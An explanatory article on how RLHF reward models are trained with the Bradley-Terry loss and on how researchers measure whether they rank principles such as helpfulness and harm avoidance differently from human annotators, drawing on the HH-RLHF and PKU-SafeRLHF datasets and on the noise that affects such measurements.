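# Why reward models rank principles differently from the people who labelled their training data

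## How human choices are turned into a reward model

A reward model is a machine learning model that scores an AI system's response with a single number. The higher the score, the more likely people should be to choose that response over another. Companies that build chatbots need a reward model because a chatbot in training writes far more text than people could grade. People judge a comparatively small sample of responses, and developers fit the reward model to those judgements and then use it to do the grading.

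In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), annotators, usually paid workers, choose the better of two responses to the same prompt. Developers fit a reward model to many thousands of these choices. They then train the chatbot's language model to write responses that the reward model scores highly, with a penalty that keeps it close to the original model.

An annotator who compares two responses applies standards. A principle is a stated standard, such as "be helpful" or "respect privacy". Often every relevant principle favours the same response, but sometimes two conflict and the annotator has to side with one. *AI Alignment at Your Discretion* (Buyl, Khalaf and colleagues, 2025) found on two public datasets that reward models only roughly matched annotators in how they resolved these conflicts, and that they ranked some principles differently from the people whose choices had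 trained them.

### From prompt to score

Suppose a user asks a chatbot for the personal email address of a named schoolteacher. Response A gives an address. Response B says the address is private and suggests writing to the school office instead. A does what the user wanted, while B protects the teacher, who is not in the conversation. An annotator reads both and picks B. This choice adds one row to the dataset, a preference pair made up of the prompt, the chosen response B and the rejected response A.

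Developers usually build the reward model from a pretrained language model (the base model) by adding a scoring head, a small final layer that outputs one number. The model takes the prompt *x* and one response *y* and returns a score, *r*(*x*, *y*), so it scores A and B separately.

The link between scores and choices is a formula that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952 for ranking things by paired comparison. Under the Bradley-Terry model, the probability that a person prefers A to B is

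$$P(A \succ B \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,A) - r(x,B)\big), \qquad \sigma(m) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-m}}$$

The difference between the two scores is the margin, and the logistic function σ turns any margin into a probability. A margin of 0 gives 50%, a margin of 1 gives 73% and a margin of 3 gives 95%.

Training adjusts the model's parameters to make the annotators' actual choices as probable as possible. Developers do this by minimising a loss:

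$$\mathcal{L} = -\,\mathbb{E}\big[\log \sigma\big(r(x,y^{+}) - r(x,y^{-})\big)\big]$$

Here *y*⁺ is the chosen response, *y*⁻ is the rejected one, and the expectation is an average over the dataset. Suppose that early in training the model gives A a score of 1.2 and B a score of 0.4. The chosen response, B, has a margin of −0.8, so the formula gives the annotator's choice a probability of 31% and the loss on this pair is 1.17. A training step pushes B's score up and A's score down, with a force equal to one minus that probability, here 0.69. If the annotator had chosen A, the loss would have been 0.37 and the force 0.31. Once B leads by 3 points, the force is down to 0.05 and the pair hardly affects the model.

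The loss depends only on the margin between the two scores, so adding ten to both changes nothing. When people disagree, the loss is lowest at the margin that matches their split. If 70 out of 100 annotators would choose B, the best margin for B is ln(0.7/0.3), about 0.85, which the formula converts back into 70%. This match between implied probabilities and real rates of choice is called calibration. But a dataset rarely contains 100 verdicts on one pair. Where it contains only one, the model can arrive at something like 70% only by pooling the pair with similar ones, and which pairs count as similar depends on the model.

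Developers usually test a reward model by its pairwise accuracy, the share of held-out preference pairs in which it gives the chosen response the higher score. Random guessing yields 50%. Tanwar and Atanasova (2026), in *Understanding Helpfulness and Harmless Tension in Reward Models*, trained reward models from six small language models on Anthropic's preference data and got average accuracies between 64% and 75%. Accuracy doesn't measure how far apart the two scores are, and it averages over every kind of pair. If privacy clashed with helpfulness in 2% of the pairs, a reward model could disagree with the annotators on all of them and lose at most two percentage points of accuracy.

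The same paper has an example similar to the schoolteacher one. Tanwar and Atanasova trained some models only on comparisons for helpfulness, some only on comparisons for harmlessness, and some on both. On a request involving email, the harmlessness model scored the refusal higher, which they attribute to privacy. The helpfulness model and the combined model both scored the informative answer higher. So which of two responses scores higher can depend on which labels were used in training. The combined model also gave the informative answer a lower score than the helpfulness model did, but that comparison means little on its own because the loss determines only the differences between scores, not their absolute level.

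### What a label leaves out

The row for the schoolteacher pair records that B won, but not why. It would be the same whether the annotator cared about the teacher's privacy, suspected that the address in A was made up, or liked B's tone.

Buyl and colleagues illustrate the problem with a user who feels tired and cannot concentrate. One reply tells the user to relax and sleep. The other two send them to a doctor, one with a warning about brain tumours and one with some reassurance. The annotator's choice depends on how they rank three principles: being accurate, referring people to experts, and reducing the patient's anxiety. Inferring the ranking from the choice is harder, because several rankings can lead to the same choice. The choice also doesn't determine how to judge a reply with slightly different wording, which the reward model has to do.

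Training usually discards the strength of the preference as well. In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) let Anthropic's workers mark how strongly they preferred a response. The researchers then discarded the comparisons with the weakest preference and weighted the rest equally, so training treated mild and strong preferences the same. Lambert notes in *Lecture 8* of a course on RLHF that almost everyone reduces graded comparisons to "chosen" and "rejected" to suit the Bradley-Terry loss. The resulting score combines the effects of helpfulness, honesty, harmlessness, tone, format, length, the annotator's culture and the design of the labelling screen.

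In some projects, written instructions narrow the range of reasons behind labellers' choices. OpenAI gave the labellers for its InstructGPT model pages of guidance on ranking responses as helpful, truthful and harmless. It published the guidance in 2022 and later took it down. Lambert keeps a copy online and says that laboratories normally keep such documents private. At Anthropic, by contrast, Bai and colleagues "largely" let crowdworkers "use their own intuitions" about what was helpful and harmful. They told workers that lying isn't helpful but did not expect them to check facts, and workers often preferred responses with broken links. The researchers reasoned that a large, varied collection of judgements might be worth as much as a smaller, more heavily checked one. That may be right for training a good assistant, but this approach leaves no document against which to check the order of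 principles in the labels, so anyone who wants to know that order has to infer it from the choices.

### Two datasets: HH-RLHF and PKU-SafeRLHF

Much of the evidence on principles in reward models comes from two collections of preference pairs, both public.

Anthropic's collection is HH-RLHF, where HH stands for "helpful and harmless". The annotators were US-based workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, who supplied about 80% of the data, and freelancers on Upwork. Bai and colleagues chose which workers to keep by how well they wrote in conversation with the model, rather than by whether their choices agreed with anyone else's. When they made this selection, roughly 20 people had produced about 80% of the data.

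The workers did two separate tasks. For helpfulness, they asked a model for advice or for help with some piece of work, and at each turn chose the more helpful and honest of two responses. For harmlessness, they tried to provoke the model, for instance by asking it to help plan a bank robbery, and chose the more *harmful* response. A developer who wants a harmless model has to read that second kind of label in reverse. Anthropic gathered the data in three rounds, and the paper gives these approximate counts:

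| Round of collection | Helpfulness pairs | Harmlessness pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Base: responses from an early model | 44,000 | 42,000 |
| Rejection sampling: an early reward model picks from several candidate responses, most often 16 | 52,000 | 2,000 |
| Online: responses from models already trained with RLHF, updated about weekly | 22,000 | none |
| Total | 118,000 | 44,000 |

Workers judged helpfulness in one task and harm in the other, so neither task required them to weigh helpfulness against harmlessness. A reward model trained on both sets of data still has to give one score to a response that is both useful and risky. The rate at which it trades one quality for the other depends on the proportions of the two sets, the prompts in each, and how the model generalises from them. The two sets also conflict, since Bai and colleagues found that a model trained mainly on one performed much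 worse than chance on the other. Models trained on both could still learn to be helpful in one setting and to favour refusal in the other.

A group at Peking University built the PKU-SafeRLHF dataset from 44,600 prompts, 78% of them machine-written and most of them designed to invite harm (Ji, Hong and colleagues, 2024, *PKU-SafeRLHF*). Small language models from the Llama family wrote the responses. The dataset has 265,000 question-and-answer pairs labelled for safety, type of harm and severity, and 166,800 preference pairs. The annotators were 28 full-time workers with experience labelling text for commercial language models, according to the version in conference proceedings (Ji, Hong and colleagues, 2025, *PKU-SafeRLHF*).

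This dataset is useful for studying principles because annotators judged helpfulness and harmlessness separately on the same two responses. They also gave a single overall preference, which required them to make the trade-off themselves. The paper reports only the total number of preference pairs, not a count for each kind of label. In one of its examples, a user wants to break into a government database, and both responses go along with the request. The annotators marked response A as more helpful and response B as less harmful. In another example, about bribing an official, they judged the response that warned the user against it both more helpful and less harmful. An overall label can show which principle comes first only when the two judgments favour different responses, as they do in the database example.

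These workers also had far more guidance than Anthropic's. Their handbook ranked accuracy as the most important part of helpfulness, followed by the amount of relevant information and then obedience to instructions. It treated safety as a separate dimension that often conflicts with the others. The workers saw suggested labels and analysis from GPT-4, an OpenAI model, before choosing their own labels. GPT-4 then inspected a fifth of the labelled data, and a batch went back for relabelling if fewer than 80% of the inspected labels passed. Human inspectors and the researchers checked further samples.

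The two approaches led to very different levels of agreement between researchers and crowdworkers. At Anthropic, the two groups agreed on about 63% of a sample of some 320 comparisons, which Bai and colleagues call poor. At Peking University, the figure was 83.8%. Clearer instructions probably explain part of the difference, but workers who see GPT-4's opinion first will tend to converge on it, and the inspections removed batches that strayed too far. PKU-SafeRLHF's annotators therefore worked under GPT-4's influence, and a reward model that reproduces their priorities also reproduces some of GPT-4's.

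### Reward models beside written rubrics

HH-RLHF is old for the field but still heavily used. Tanwar and Atanasova counted over 28,000 downloads a month as of October 2026, and more than 501 public reward models trained on it. Developers now also use other graders alongside scalar reward models of this kind. For mathematics and code, they can often check an answer by rule or by running a test, and Lambert describes preferences as what they fall back on when no answer is correct. Wu's survey *Sailing by the Stars* (2025) also reports growing use of generative reward models, which are language models that write a critique of a response and can reason step by step to do so. Developers can give such a model a written rubric stating that privacy outranks helpfulness. The model may not follow the rubric faithfully, but developers can check its judgments against the text. A scalar reward model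 has no written rubric, and its order of principles exists only in its parameters and is visible only in its scores.

The order of principles can change at several points between the annotator's choice and the reward model's scores. The dataset may contain too few pairs in which two particular principles conflict, or annotators may have resolved the same conflict in opposite ways. The model may fit the labels using features that only correlated with the annotators' reasons, such as length or tone. It also starts from a base model already trained on a great deal of human writing, and it has to fit every principle into one set of parameters and one number. Where does the order change, and how much of the apparent change is real?

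## How a ranking of principles is measured in people and in reward models

To compare how a reward model and its annotators rank principles, researchers have to infer both rankings from choices between responses, using the same method. Buyl and colleagues treat each case in which two principles favour different responses as a match, won by the principle whose response the annotator picks. With enough matches, every principle gets a rating, as chess players do from tournament results, and the ratings put the principles in order. The same matches also give a ranking for the reward model, with the response it scores higher counted as its choice.

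### Sorting the pairs

The method requires a list of principles, and neither HH-RLHF nor PKU-SafeRLHF came with a complete one. Buyl and colleagues took 21 seed statements from Collective Constitutional AI, a project in which members of the public proposed principles for a chatbot and voted on them. The list includes "be helpful", "be obedient", "avoid harm", "reject cruelty", "protect free speech" and "respect non-Western views". It has nothing on privacy, so the schoolteacher's email address would have to come under a broader principle, such as "avoid harm". The researchers don't argue that this list is the right one, and their definitions work with any other list.

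The researchers then used GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, to judge which response in each pair adhered more to a given principle, or whether neither clearly did. They judged each principle separately, giving the model the prompt, the two responses and the principle, but not the annotator's choice. They ran each comparison with the responses in both orders and dropped the cases in which the order changed the answer (0.7% on HH-RLHF and 3% on PKU-SafeRLHF).

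Call the two responses A and B. For each principle *c*, let *p_c* be +1 if the principle favours A, −1 if it favours B and 0 if it favours neither. Every pair of responses then falls into one of three classes:

- **Consensus:** at least one principle favours a response, and no principle favours the other one.
- **Conflict:** at least two principles favour different responses, so that *p_c* × *p_c′* = −1 for some *c* and *c′*.
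- **Indifference:** *p_c* = 0 for every principle on the list.

About 15 to 20% of the test pairs in the two datasets contained a conflict, and the rest were cases of consensus or indifference. The HH-RLHF test set has 2,354 pairs, all from the harmlessness half of the collection, so its ranking is based on roughly 350 to 470 conflicting pairs. PKU-SafeRLHF has 16,422 test pairs. In both datasets, each principle taken alone favoured neither response in more than half of the pairs.

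In one conflict from HH-RLHF, a user wants to convince a friend to adopt atheism. Response A asks how the user would like to persuade the friend. Response B asks whether it would help to know how belief in God can be good for the friend. GPT-4o judged A more helpful and more obedient, and B better at balancing both sides and avoiding harm. The annotator chose B, which counts as four wins because "balance both sides" and "avoid harm" each beat both "be helpful" and "be obedient".

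### From wins to a ranking

Let *a* be the annotator's choice, +1 for A and −1 for B. For a reward model, *a* is the sign of the margin *r*(*x*, A) − *r*(*x*, B). The supremacy of one principle over another is the share of their conflicts in which the annotator sides with it:

$$S_a(c > c') = P\big(a \times p_c = 1 \;\big|\; p_c \times p_{c'} = -1\big)$$

If "avoid harm" and "be helpful" conflict 60 times and an annotator sides with "avoid harm" in 40 of them, the supremacy of "avoid harm" over "be helpful" is 67%, and the reverse is 33%. *Growth First, Care Second?* (2026) uses a similar "winning rate" to study how chatbots trade off four values in everyday dilemmas. Each value's overall score is the average of its winning rates against the other three.

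Buyl and colleagues fit a model instead, and it is the Bradley-Terry model again, with principles in place of responses. Each principle gets a weight *w_c*, its priority. The difference between two weights predicts how often the annotator sides with one principle over the other:

$$S_a(c > c') \approx \sigma(w_c - w_{c'})$$

The best weights are those that make the observed wins as probable as possible, which means maximising

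$$\sum_{c,\,c'} f_{cc'}\Big[S_a(c>c')\log\sigma(w_c-w_{c'}) + S_a(c'>c)\log\sigma(w_{c'}-w_c)\Big]$$

where *f_cc′* is the share of all response pairs in which the two principles conflict. Frequent conflicts therefore influence the weights more than rare ones. A principle that wins all its conflicts, or loses all of them, has no finite best weight, and the method places it at the top or bottom of the ranking.

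These weights can also be expressed as chess-style ratings. *From Uncertain Judgments to Calibrated Rankings* (2026) gives a formula for chatbot leaderboards that multiplies the weight by 400/ln 10, about 174, and adds 1,500. A principle whose weight is one unit higher than another's would be rated about 174 points higher and win 73% of their conflicts.

The last step compares two annotators. The discretion discrepancy is the share of principle pairs that they put in opposite order:

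$$D(a, a') = \frac{\text{number of principle pairs in opposite order}}{n(n-1)/2}$$

This is the normalised Kendall tau distance for *n* principles. The researchers use a version that corrects for ties, (1 − τ_b)/2, which gives the same result when there are no ties. The discrepancy is 0% for identical rankings, 100% for exactly reversed ones, and 50% on average for two rankings drawn at random.

### A worked example

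Suppose a list of three principles includes privacy, and a dataset contains 180 conflicts, each between only two of the three. The counts are invented.

| Conflict | Number of cases | Person sides with the first principle | Reward model sides with the first principle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Respect privacy against be helpful | 90 | 72 (80%) | 60 (67%) |
| Avoid harm against be helpful | 60 | 40 (67%) | 45 (75%) |
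| Respect privacy against avoid harm | 30 | 20 (67%) | 12 (40%) |

Only differences between weights matter, so "be helpful" can be given a weight of 0. For the person, privacy beats helpfulness by 4 to 1, so its weight is ln 4, or 1.39. Harm beats helpfulness by 2 to 1, so its weight is ln 2, or 0.69. These two weights predict that privacy will beat harm 67% of the time, and it does. The same calculation for the reward model gives 0.69 for privacy and 1.10 for harm.

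The person therefore ranks privacy first, harm second and helpfulness third, while the reward model ranks harm first, privacy second and helpfulness third. The two rankings differ on one of the three pairs of principles, so the discrepancy is 33%.

The discrepancy depends only on the two orders, so a reward model can decide many cases differently from the person without changing it. In the example, the reward model decides at least 12 conflicts between privacy and helpfulness differently from the person, but privacy still ranks above helpfulness, so the discrepancy stays the same. The reward model could differ from the person in as few as 8 conflicts between privacy and harm, but those reverse the order of the two principles.

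The counts above fit the model exactly, which real counts hardly ever do. Suppose the person had sided with privacy in only 12 of its 30 conflicts with harm, and all the other counts stayed the same. The best-fitting weights would then be about 1.13 for privacy and 1.01 for harm. Privacy would still rank first, despite losing most of its conflicts with harm, because it wins so many of its conflicts with helpfulness. The discrepancy would also still be 33%, although the person and the reward model would now side with privacy over harm at the same rate. Two annotators' rankings can therefore put a pair of principles in opposite order even when both annotators treat the conflict between that pair the same way, because they treat a third principle differently.

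Some principles can only be ordered in this indirect way. In PKU-SafeRLHF, "reject cruelty" and "support democracy" never conflict, so their relative position depends entirely on the outcomes of their conflicts with other principles. By contrast, "be helpful" and "avoid human-like identity" are among the pairs that conflict most often.

### The annotators' own ranking

On HH-RLHF, human annotators gave the highest priority to "reject conspiracy theories", "avoid racism and sexism" and "reject cruelty". "Be helpful", "be obedient" and "protect free speech" were near the bottom. Helpfulness ranked low, as expected, since these labels come from the task in which workers looked for the more harmful response. The ranking describes the workers' choices on these prompts and under these instructions, not their general view of what matters. No principle won or lost all its conflicts, so the workers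 were not following a strict hierarchy.

Since a label doesn't include the annotator's reason, a principle can also get credit for a win without having influenced the choice. In another HH-RLHF conversation, a user with no work experience wants to invent some for a résumé. The annotator preferred a response that asked whether the résumé was bad because the user hadn't done the things on it. The other response offered to help fix the résumé. According to GPT-4o, the preferred response did better on "prioritize common good" and "avoid professional advice". Both principles get credit for the win, although it is hard to believe that the annotator chose the response because it avoided professional advice.

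*Beyond Preferences* (Bell, Neubauer da Costa Schertel et al., 2026) gives a similar case from HelpSteer2, a dataset in which annotators explained their choices. An annotator preferred the longer, more detailed of two replies to a message in nonsense words, but explained that the shorter one sounded a little snarky and dismissive. A high priority therefore means only that an annotator's or reward model's choices tend to agree with a principle when it conflicts with others.

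Buyl and colleagues also measured how often annotators went against a consensus, a rate they call discretion arbitrariness. Human annotators did so in 28.9% of consensus cases on HH-RLHF and 14.4% on PKU-SafeRLHF. The two reward models that the researchers trained did so less often, in about 22 to 23% of cases on HH-RLHF and 13 to 14% on PKU-SafeRLHF. One plausible explanation is that a reward model learns what many annotators' choices have in common and cannot reproduce each annotator's one-off decisions.

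"Arbitrariness" is a harsh name for this rate. A single principle is enough for a consensus if the other 20 favour neither response. An annotator who went against that principle to choose the better-written response would count as arbitrary, because the list has no principle about writing. Razeghi (2026), in *Principles Do Not Apply Themselves*, would rather describe these cases as misreading or ignoring the text of the principles, but that doesn't fit well either, because the annotators had not been working from these 21 statements. The rate also depends on who decides what the principles favour. When GPT-4o chose between the responses itself, it went against the consensus in less than 1% of cases, as expected, because the consensus was made up of its own judgements.

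### How far the reward models moved

Buyl and colleagues trained two reward models on each dataset, one from Llama-3 8B and one from Mistral-7B, base models that had not been through RLHF. They also tested the most downloaded public reward model for each dataset, the chatbots they trained with their own reward models, and three commercial chatbots of the time.

The 21 principles form 21 × 20 / 2 = 210 pairs, so a discrepancy of 14.3% means that about 30 pairs are in a different order. The table gives each discrepancy from the human annotators' overall preferences, with the approximate number of pairs in brackets.

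| Source of the choices | HH-RLHF | PKU-SafeRLHF |
|---|---|---|
| Reward model from Llama-3 8B | 14.3% (30) | 15.9% (33) |
| Reward model from Mistral-7B | 20.5% (43) | 16.1% (34) |
| Most downloaded reward model | 28.4% (60) | 36.3% (76) |
| Human annotators judging helpfulness only | no such labels | 25.6% (54) |
| Human annotators judging safety only | no such labels | 32.1% (67) |
| Llama-3 8B chatbot before RLHF | 69.0% (145) | 51.3% (108) |
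| Llama-3 8B chatbot after RLHF | 71.2% (150) | 51.9% (109) |
| Mistral-7B chatbot before RLHF | 39.1% (82) | 42.3% (89) |
| Mistral-7B chatbot after RLHF | 43.9% (92) | 48.2% (101) |
| GPT-4o | 35.1% (74) | 25.1% (53) |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 36.6% (77) | 22.2% (47) |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 52.8% (111) | 16.1% (34) |

Buyl and colleagues mainly found that reward models trained on a dataset's own labels ended up fairly close to the people who had produced those labels, while the language models trained on those reward models were much further away. They write that the reward models "mirror human annotators quite well". Their paper is evidence that reward models reorder some principles, but not that they replace their annotators' values with others.

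In PKU-SafeRLHF, the ranking implied by the annotators' helpfulness judgements differs from their overall ranking on 54 pairs of principles, and the ranking implied by their safety judgements differs on 67. The reward models' rankings differ from the annotators' overall ranking on only 33 or 34 pairs. Asking people a different question therefore changed the order more than replacing them with a reward model did.

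The priority of individual principles could still change a lot. On HH-RLHF, the Mistral reward model gave "respect non-Western views" far less priority than the annotators had, and on PKU-SafeRLHF, the reward model from the same base gave "support democracy" far more priority than they had. GPT-4o interpreted these names broadly. "Support democracy" could cover a response that merely avoided undermining the government, so a developer who read the name literally could misjudge what had changed.

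Pairwise accuracy does not reveal these movements, so a developer who saw only accuracy would have no reason to ask about non-Western views. On HH-RLHF, the Llama-3 reward model agreed with the annotators on 75.3% of pairs and the Mistral one on 75.0%, yet their discrepancies were 14.3% and 20.5%. The difference between the two discrepancies is uncertain, because each has a standard error of about five to six percentage points.

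### Why the popular reward models are a weaker test

Among the reward models, the two public ones that Buyl and colleagues downloaded show the largest discrepancies, but both were also trained on data other than the labels in question. Their results are therefore the least informative about how training a reward model on those labels changes the order of principles. Measuring that effect requires a reward model trained only on those labels.

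The reward model for HH-RLHF comes from OpenAssistant, an open-source project. Its repository page, OpenAssistant's *reward-model-deberta-v3-large-v2* (2023), lists HH-RLHF, comparisons of summaries, comparisons of answers from OpenAI's WebGPT, and a synthetic set of instructions and responses as training data. The page doesn't restrict HH-RLHF to the harmlessness half, which Buyl and colleagues used to train and test their own models. If the model also learned from the helpfulness half and from judgements of summaries, it would be expected to rank helpfulness differently from workers who were looking for harm. Its model card, OpenAssistant's *Reward model trained from human feedback*, reports an accuracy of 69.25% on Anthropic's labels, compared with about 75% for the two models in the study, though the test sets may differ.

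The public model for PKU-SafeRLHF is further removed from that dataset's annotators. According to NC Research's *Model Card for Llama-3-OffsetBias-RM-8B*, its developers merged an existing reward model with one they had trained on part of the existing model's data plus their own OffsetBias dataset. They wanted the result to be more robust to common evaluation biases. The card doesn't mention PKU-SafeRLHF, so any labels from it must have come in through the existing model's data. Some of the 76 reordered pairs may reflect other people's preferences, and some may be corrections the developers intended.

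The figures for these two models matter to anyone who plans to use one of them. A developer who downloads a popular reward model because it was trained on a certain dataset can't assume that it ranks principles as that dataset's annotators did.

### The language models

In the table's rows for language models, the Llama-3 chatbot trained by RLHF with the study's own reward models put about 150 of the 210 pairs in a different order from the HH-RLHF annotators, more than a random ranking would on average. Buyl and colleagues conclude that RLHF may not be enough to transfer human priorities from a reward model to a chatbot.

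However, the gap existed before RLHF. The same chatbot started at 69.0%, and in all four comparisons the discrepancy was slightly higher after RLHF, though the increases were small relative to the standard errors. The Llama-3 chatbot also went against the consensus in about two thirds of cases on HH-RLHF, both before and after training, compared with half for random choices. A model that does this may be bad at answering the question, in which case its ranking is weak evidence of its values.

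The researchers also collected choices from chatbots and reward models differently. They counted the response a reward model scored higher as its choice, and the two scores almost always differ. They asked a chatbot which of the two responses was better, allowed it to say that neither clearly was, and excluded those answers from the calculation.

Letting models decline to choose can change a ranking a great deal. *Mind the Gap* (Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues, 2026) ranked 16 values in 24 language models in two ways, from abstract questions about which value mattered more and from choices in 3,000 dilemmas. When the models could answer "depends" or "equal preference" to the abstract questions only, the two rankings agreed better than when every choice was forced. For one large Llama model, the rank correlation rose from about 0.2 to about 0.7. When the models could abstain in the dilemmas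 too, many did so most of the time, leaving too few choices for a sound ranking, and the correlation fell to around zero or below. *Mind the Gap* did not study reward models, but its result is a reason not to read the table's 14% for a reward model and 71% for a chatbot as measures of the same thing.

### What the ranking cannot show

Annotators' choices only loosely fit the rule a ranking suggests, which is to follow the higher principle when two conflict. Clifford, Amir and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in Constitutional Preference Reconstruction*, had language models write lists of principles to explain three other preference datasets, then tried to reproduce held-out choices from the option each principle favoured. Following the applicable principle that had agreed most often with the labels reproduced 60.1% of the choices, compared with 50% for guessing. Counting the principles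 on each side did about as well, at 60.7%, and a language model that read the list and made its own choice reached 64.5%. Better-written principles narrowed these differences, but none of the three methods exceeded 66%.

Their rule is stricter than the priorities of Buyl and colleagues, which only predict how often one principle will win. Still, the result suggests that choices depend heavily on factors outside any fixed order, such as how badly a response breaches a principle or how many other principles favour it. The fit in Buyl and colleagues' method accounts for neither. It treats a slight breach of a principle the same as a serious one, and counts the four wins in the atheism example as four separate results. Clifford and colleagues also found that different language models often disagreed about which response a given principle favoured, so the ranking depends partly on the choice of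 GPT-4o as judge.

Razeghi argues that an audit on fixed pairs of responses can also miss failures that appear only when a chatbot writes its own responses, for example in whether it refuses or asks a clarifying question when principles conflict. The possible error grows as the chatbot's responses differ more from those in the dataset.

The argument is about chatbots, but it also applies to reward models, because in RLHF a reward model scores a chatbot's new responses. The harmlessness pairs in HH-RLHF that Buyl and colleagues used came from an early Anthropic model. In several of their published examples, both responses are vague or evasive, and the conflict depends on small differences between them. A present-day chatbot would write longer and more careful answers to the same prompts. A reward model could match the annotators' order on the old responses but not on the new ones, and a discrepancy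 of 14.3% on the test set would not reveal that change.

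## When a departure from the labels is a distortion and when it is noise

A reward model can appear to order 30 of 210 pairs of principles differently from its annotators even when it ranks them all the same way. The test set may contain too few conflicts between two principles to show which ranks higher. The language model that judged which response each principle favours may have made mistakes. Annotators may have clicked carelessly or made choices they wouldn't repeat. Or the reward model may really rank the principles differently from the annotators. Only the last of these is a distortion, but all four raise the discrepancy in the same way.

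### Too few conflicts to settle an order

Suppose annotators side with privacy over helpfulness in 55% of all conflicts between the two, and a test set contains a random sample of 30 such conflicts. Privacy will win 16.5 of them on average. By the binomial formula, it will win fewer than 15 in 23% of samples and exactly 15 in another 12%. If half of those ties are resolved in favor of helpfulness, about 29% of samples will wrongly rank helpfulness above privacy.

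The error rate falls slowly as conflicts are added. With 100 conflicts, the wrong order appears in 16% of samples, and it takes about 270 to get below 5%. Far fewer are needed when the priority is clear. If annotators side with privacy 70% of the time, 30 conflicts give the wrong order in only about 1% of samples. Sampling error therefore mostly swaps principles that annotators treat almost alike, and these swaps add as much to the discrepancy as any others.

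The reward model's ranking has the same problem. Suppose it also favors privacy 55% of the time, but its choices vary independently of the annotators'. The two rankings would then disagree about this pair of principles in 41% of samples, even though the underlying priorities are identical. In practice the errors partly cancel, because a reward model usually makes the same choice as the annotator on a given pair of responses.

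Buyl and colleagues reduce this error by fitting all the priorities jointly. When one principle beats another at rate *p* in *n* conflicts, the estimated difference between their weights has a standard error of about

$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{n\,p\,(1-p)}}$$

A rate of 55% corresponds to a difference of ln(0.55/0.45), or 0.20. Estimated from 30 conflicts, this difference has a standard error of 0.37, almost twice its size. If privacy and helpfulness have also each conflicted 100 times with free speech and won about half of those conflicts, comparing both with free speech gives a second estimate of the difference. Combining the two estimates cuts the standard error to 0.22 and the chance of getting the order wrong from 29% to 19%. With 21 principles, up to 19 others can provide this kind of indirect comparison for any pair. The gain depends on all priorities fitting on one scale. If they don't, estimating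 all the priorities jointly can put two principles in the wrong order however many conflicts there are.

The discrepancies in the study come with bootstrap standard errors, which researchers obtain by recalculating a figure on many resampled versions of the data. Zero is the wrong comparison for the Llama-3 reward model's 14.3%, even though a standard error of 4.8 points puts it well above zero. A discrepancy can't be negative, so noise in either ranking tends to push it up, and even two samples of labels from the same people would show one.

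For a better comparison, researchers could split the labelled pairs randomly into two halves, rank the principles in each and measure the discrepancy between the rankings. A reward model's 14.3% discrepancy would be little evidence of distortion if the halves differed by 12%, but noise wouldn't explain most of it if they differed by only 3%. Buyl and colleagues don't report this check, and no other study of principle rankings appears to have done it.

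This check is routine elsewhere. *LLMAdBench* (2026), a study of people's preferences about advertising in AI responses, randomly splits its source items in half 100 times. Each time, it estimates preferences among four advert positions separately in each half, then correlates the two sets of estimates. Because each half has only half the data, the correlation *r* understates the reliability of the whole. The usual correction is 2*r*/(1 + *r*), which turns 0.6 into 0.75.

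A model can even match half of a group of survey respondents better than the other half does. *Can LLM-Simulated Respondents Pre-Test Survey Questions?* (2026) compared a language model's predictions with real survey answers. On an ideology-related measure, the predictions correlated at 0.47 with the answers from half of the respondents, while the two halves' answers correlated at 0.35 with each other. Each half's answers contained sampling noise, while the predictions had none of their own.

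Sampling error may not explain all of the discrepancy between reward models and annotators. PKU-SafeRLHF's test set has about seven times as many conflicting response pairs as HH-RLHF's. If the discrepancy came mostly from having too few conflicts, it should be much smaller on PKU-SafeRLHF, yet both trained reward models still differ from the annotators there by about 16%. This is only a hint, because the datasets also differ in many other ways.

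### Misjudged principles and careless labels

The effect of GPT-4o's mistakes depends on whether they are random. If it reverses one conflict in ten at random, a principle that truly wins 70% of the time will appear to win 66%. The same shrinkage affects the annotators and the reward model, so it doesn't favour either. But it brings the priorities closer together, so sampling error is more likely to change their order.

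Consistent mistakes are harder to detect. If GPT-4o consistently treated refusals as avoiding harm, even when no harm was at stake, "avoid harm" would get credit whenever a refusal was chosen. Buyl and colleagues swapped the order of the responses to catch unstable judgements, but a consistent misreading passes that test. As *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (2026) points out, errors that are shared and internally consistent leave no contradiction to find. Repeating the analysis with another judge helps only if the second judge makes different mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that language models' errors overlap, especially among accurate models and models that share a developer or base architecture.

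People's choices also contain errors. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten participants compared the same responses again after three days without seeing their earlier answers. Where they had first called a response only "slightly better", their choices were so inconsistent that the researchers left such cases out of their tests. Conflicts between principles probably often lead to such slight preferences, since each response has something in its favour.

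Wenbin Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, tested whether people recognise their own choices. Fifty participants chose the better of two AI responses and then explained why. On four trials each, the explanation page presented the response they had rejected as the one they had chosen. They noticed only 9% of the swaps. One participant chose a response that linked the name "morning star" to Venus, then praised the accuracy of the other response, which confused Lucifer with a planet. Explaining the wrong response doesn't prove that the original choice was careless. The participants also agreed with the existing HH-RLHF labels only 56.1% of the time, which is stronger evidence of label noise.

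Random labelling errors move every principle's win rate towards 50%. The ranking stays the same if errors are equally common for every principle, but they may not be. Suppose annotators intend to put privacy above helpfulness 80% of the time and free speech above helpfulness 70% of the time. If they choose the wrong answer by mistake in 20% of the privacy cases and never in the free speech cases, privacy's recorded rate falls to 68%, below free speech. A reward model that recovered the intended ranking would then appear to disagree with its annotators.

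Slips can also be biased in one direction. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, draw on survey research into "non-attitudes", the answers people give when they have no opinion. They removed the most inconsistent annotators from datasets of human ratings, which changed the majority verdict on harm for 18.6% of prompts and moved average ratings by more than 13 points on a 100-point scale. If those annotators had been guessing around the same average as everyone else, removing them should not have moved the ratings so far. Collecting more labels of the same kind would not remove this bias.

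Training reduces some of this noise, since a reward model mostly learns what many labels have in common. *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026) reports that a reward model still scored 75.7% on RewardBench, a public test of reward models, when half of its training labels were arbitrary, compared with 84.3% when the labels were clean.

However, noise does more damage on close calls. Wu trained reward models on HH-RLHF after reversing some of the labels. Reversing 10% at random lowered accuracy by only 0.9 points. Reversing the 30% with the smallest margins nearly destroyed the signal. One model then changed its preferred response in 40% of pairs, compared with 23% after reversing the 30% with the largest margins. If conflicts between principles are mostly close calls, a reward model could learn most of its task well and still learn the wrong priorities.

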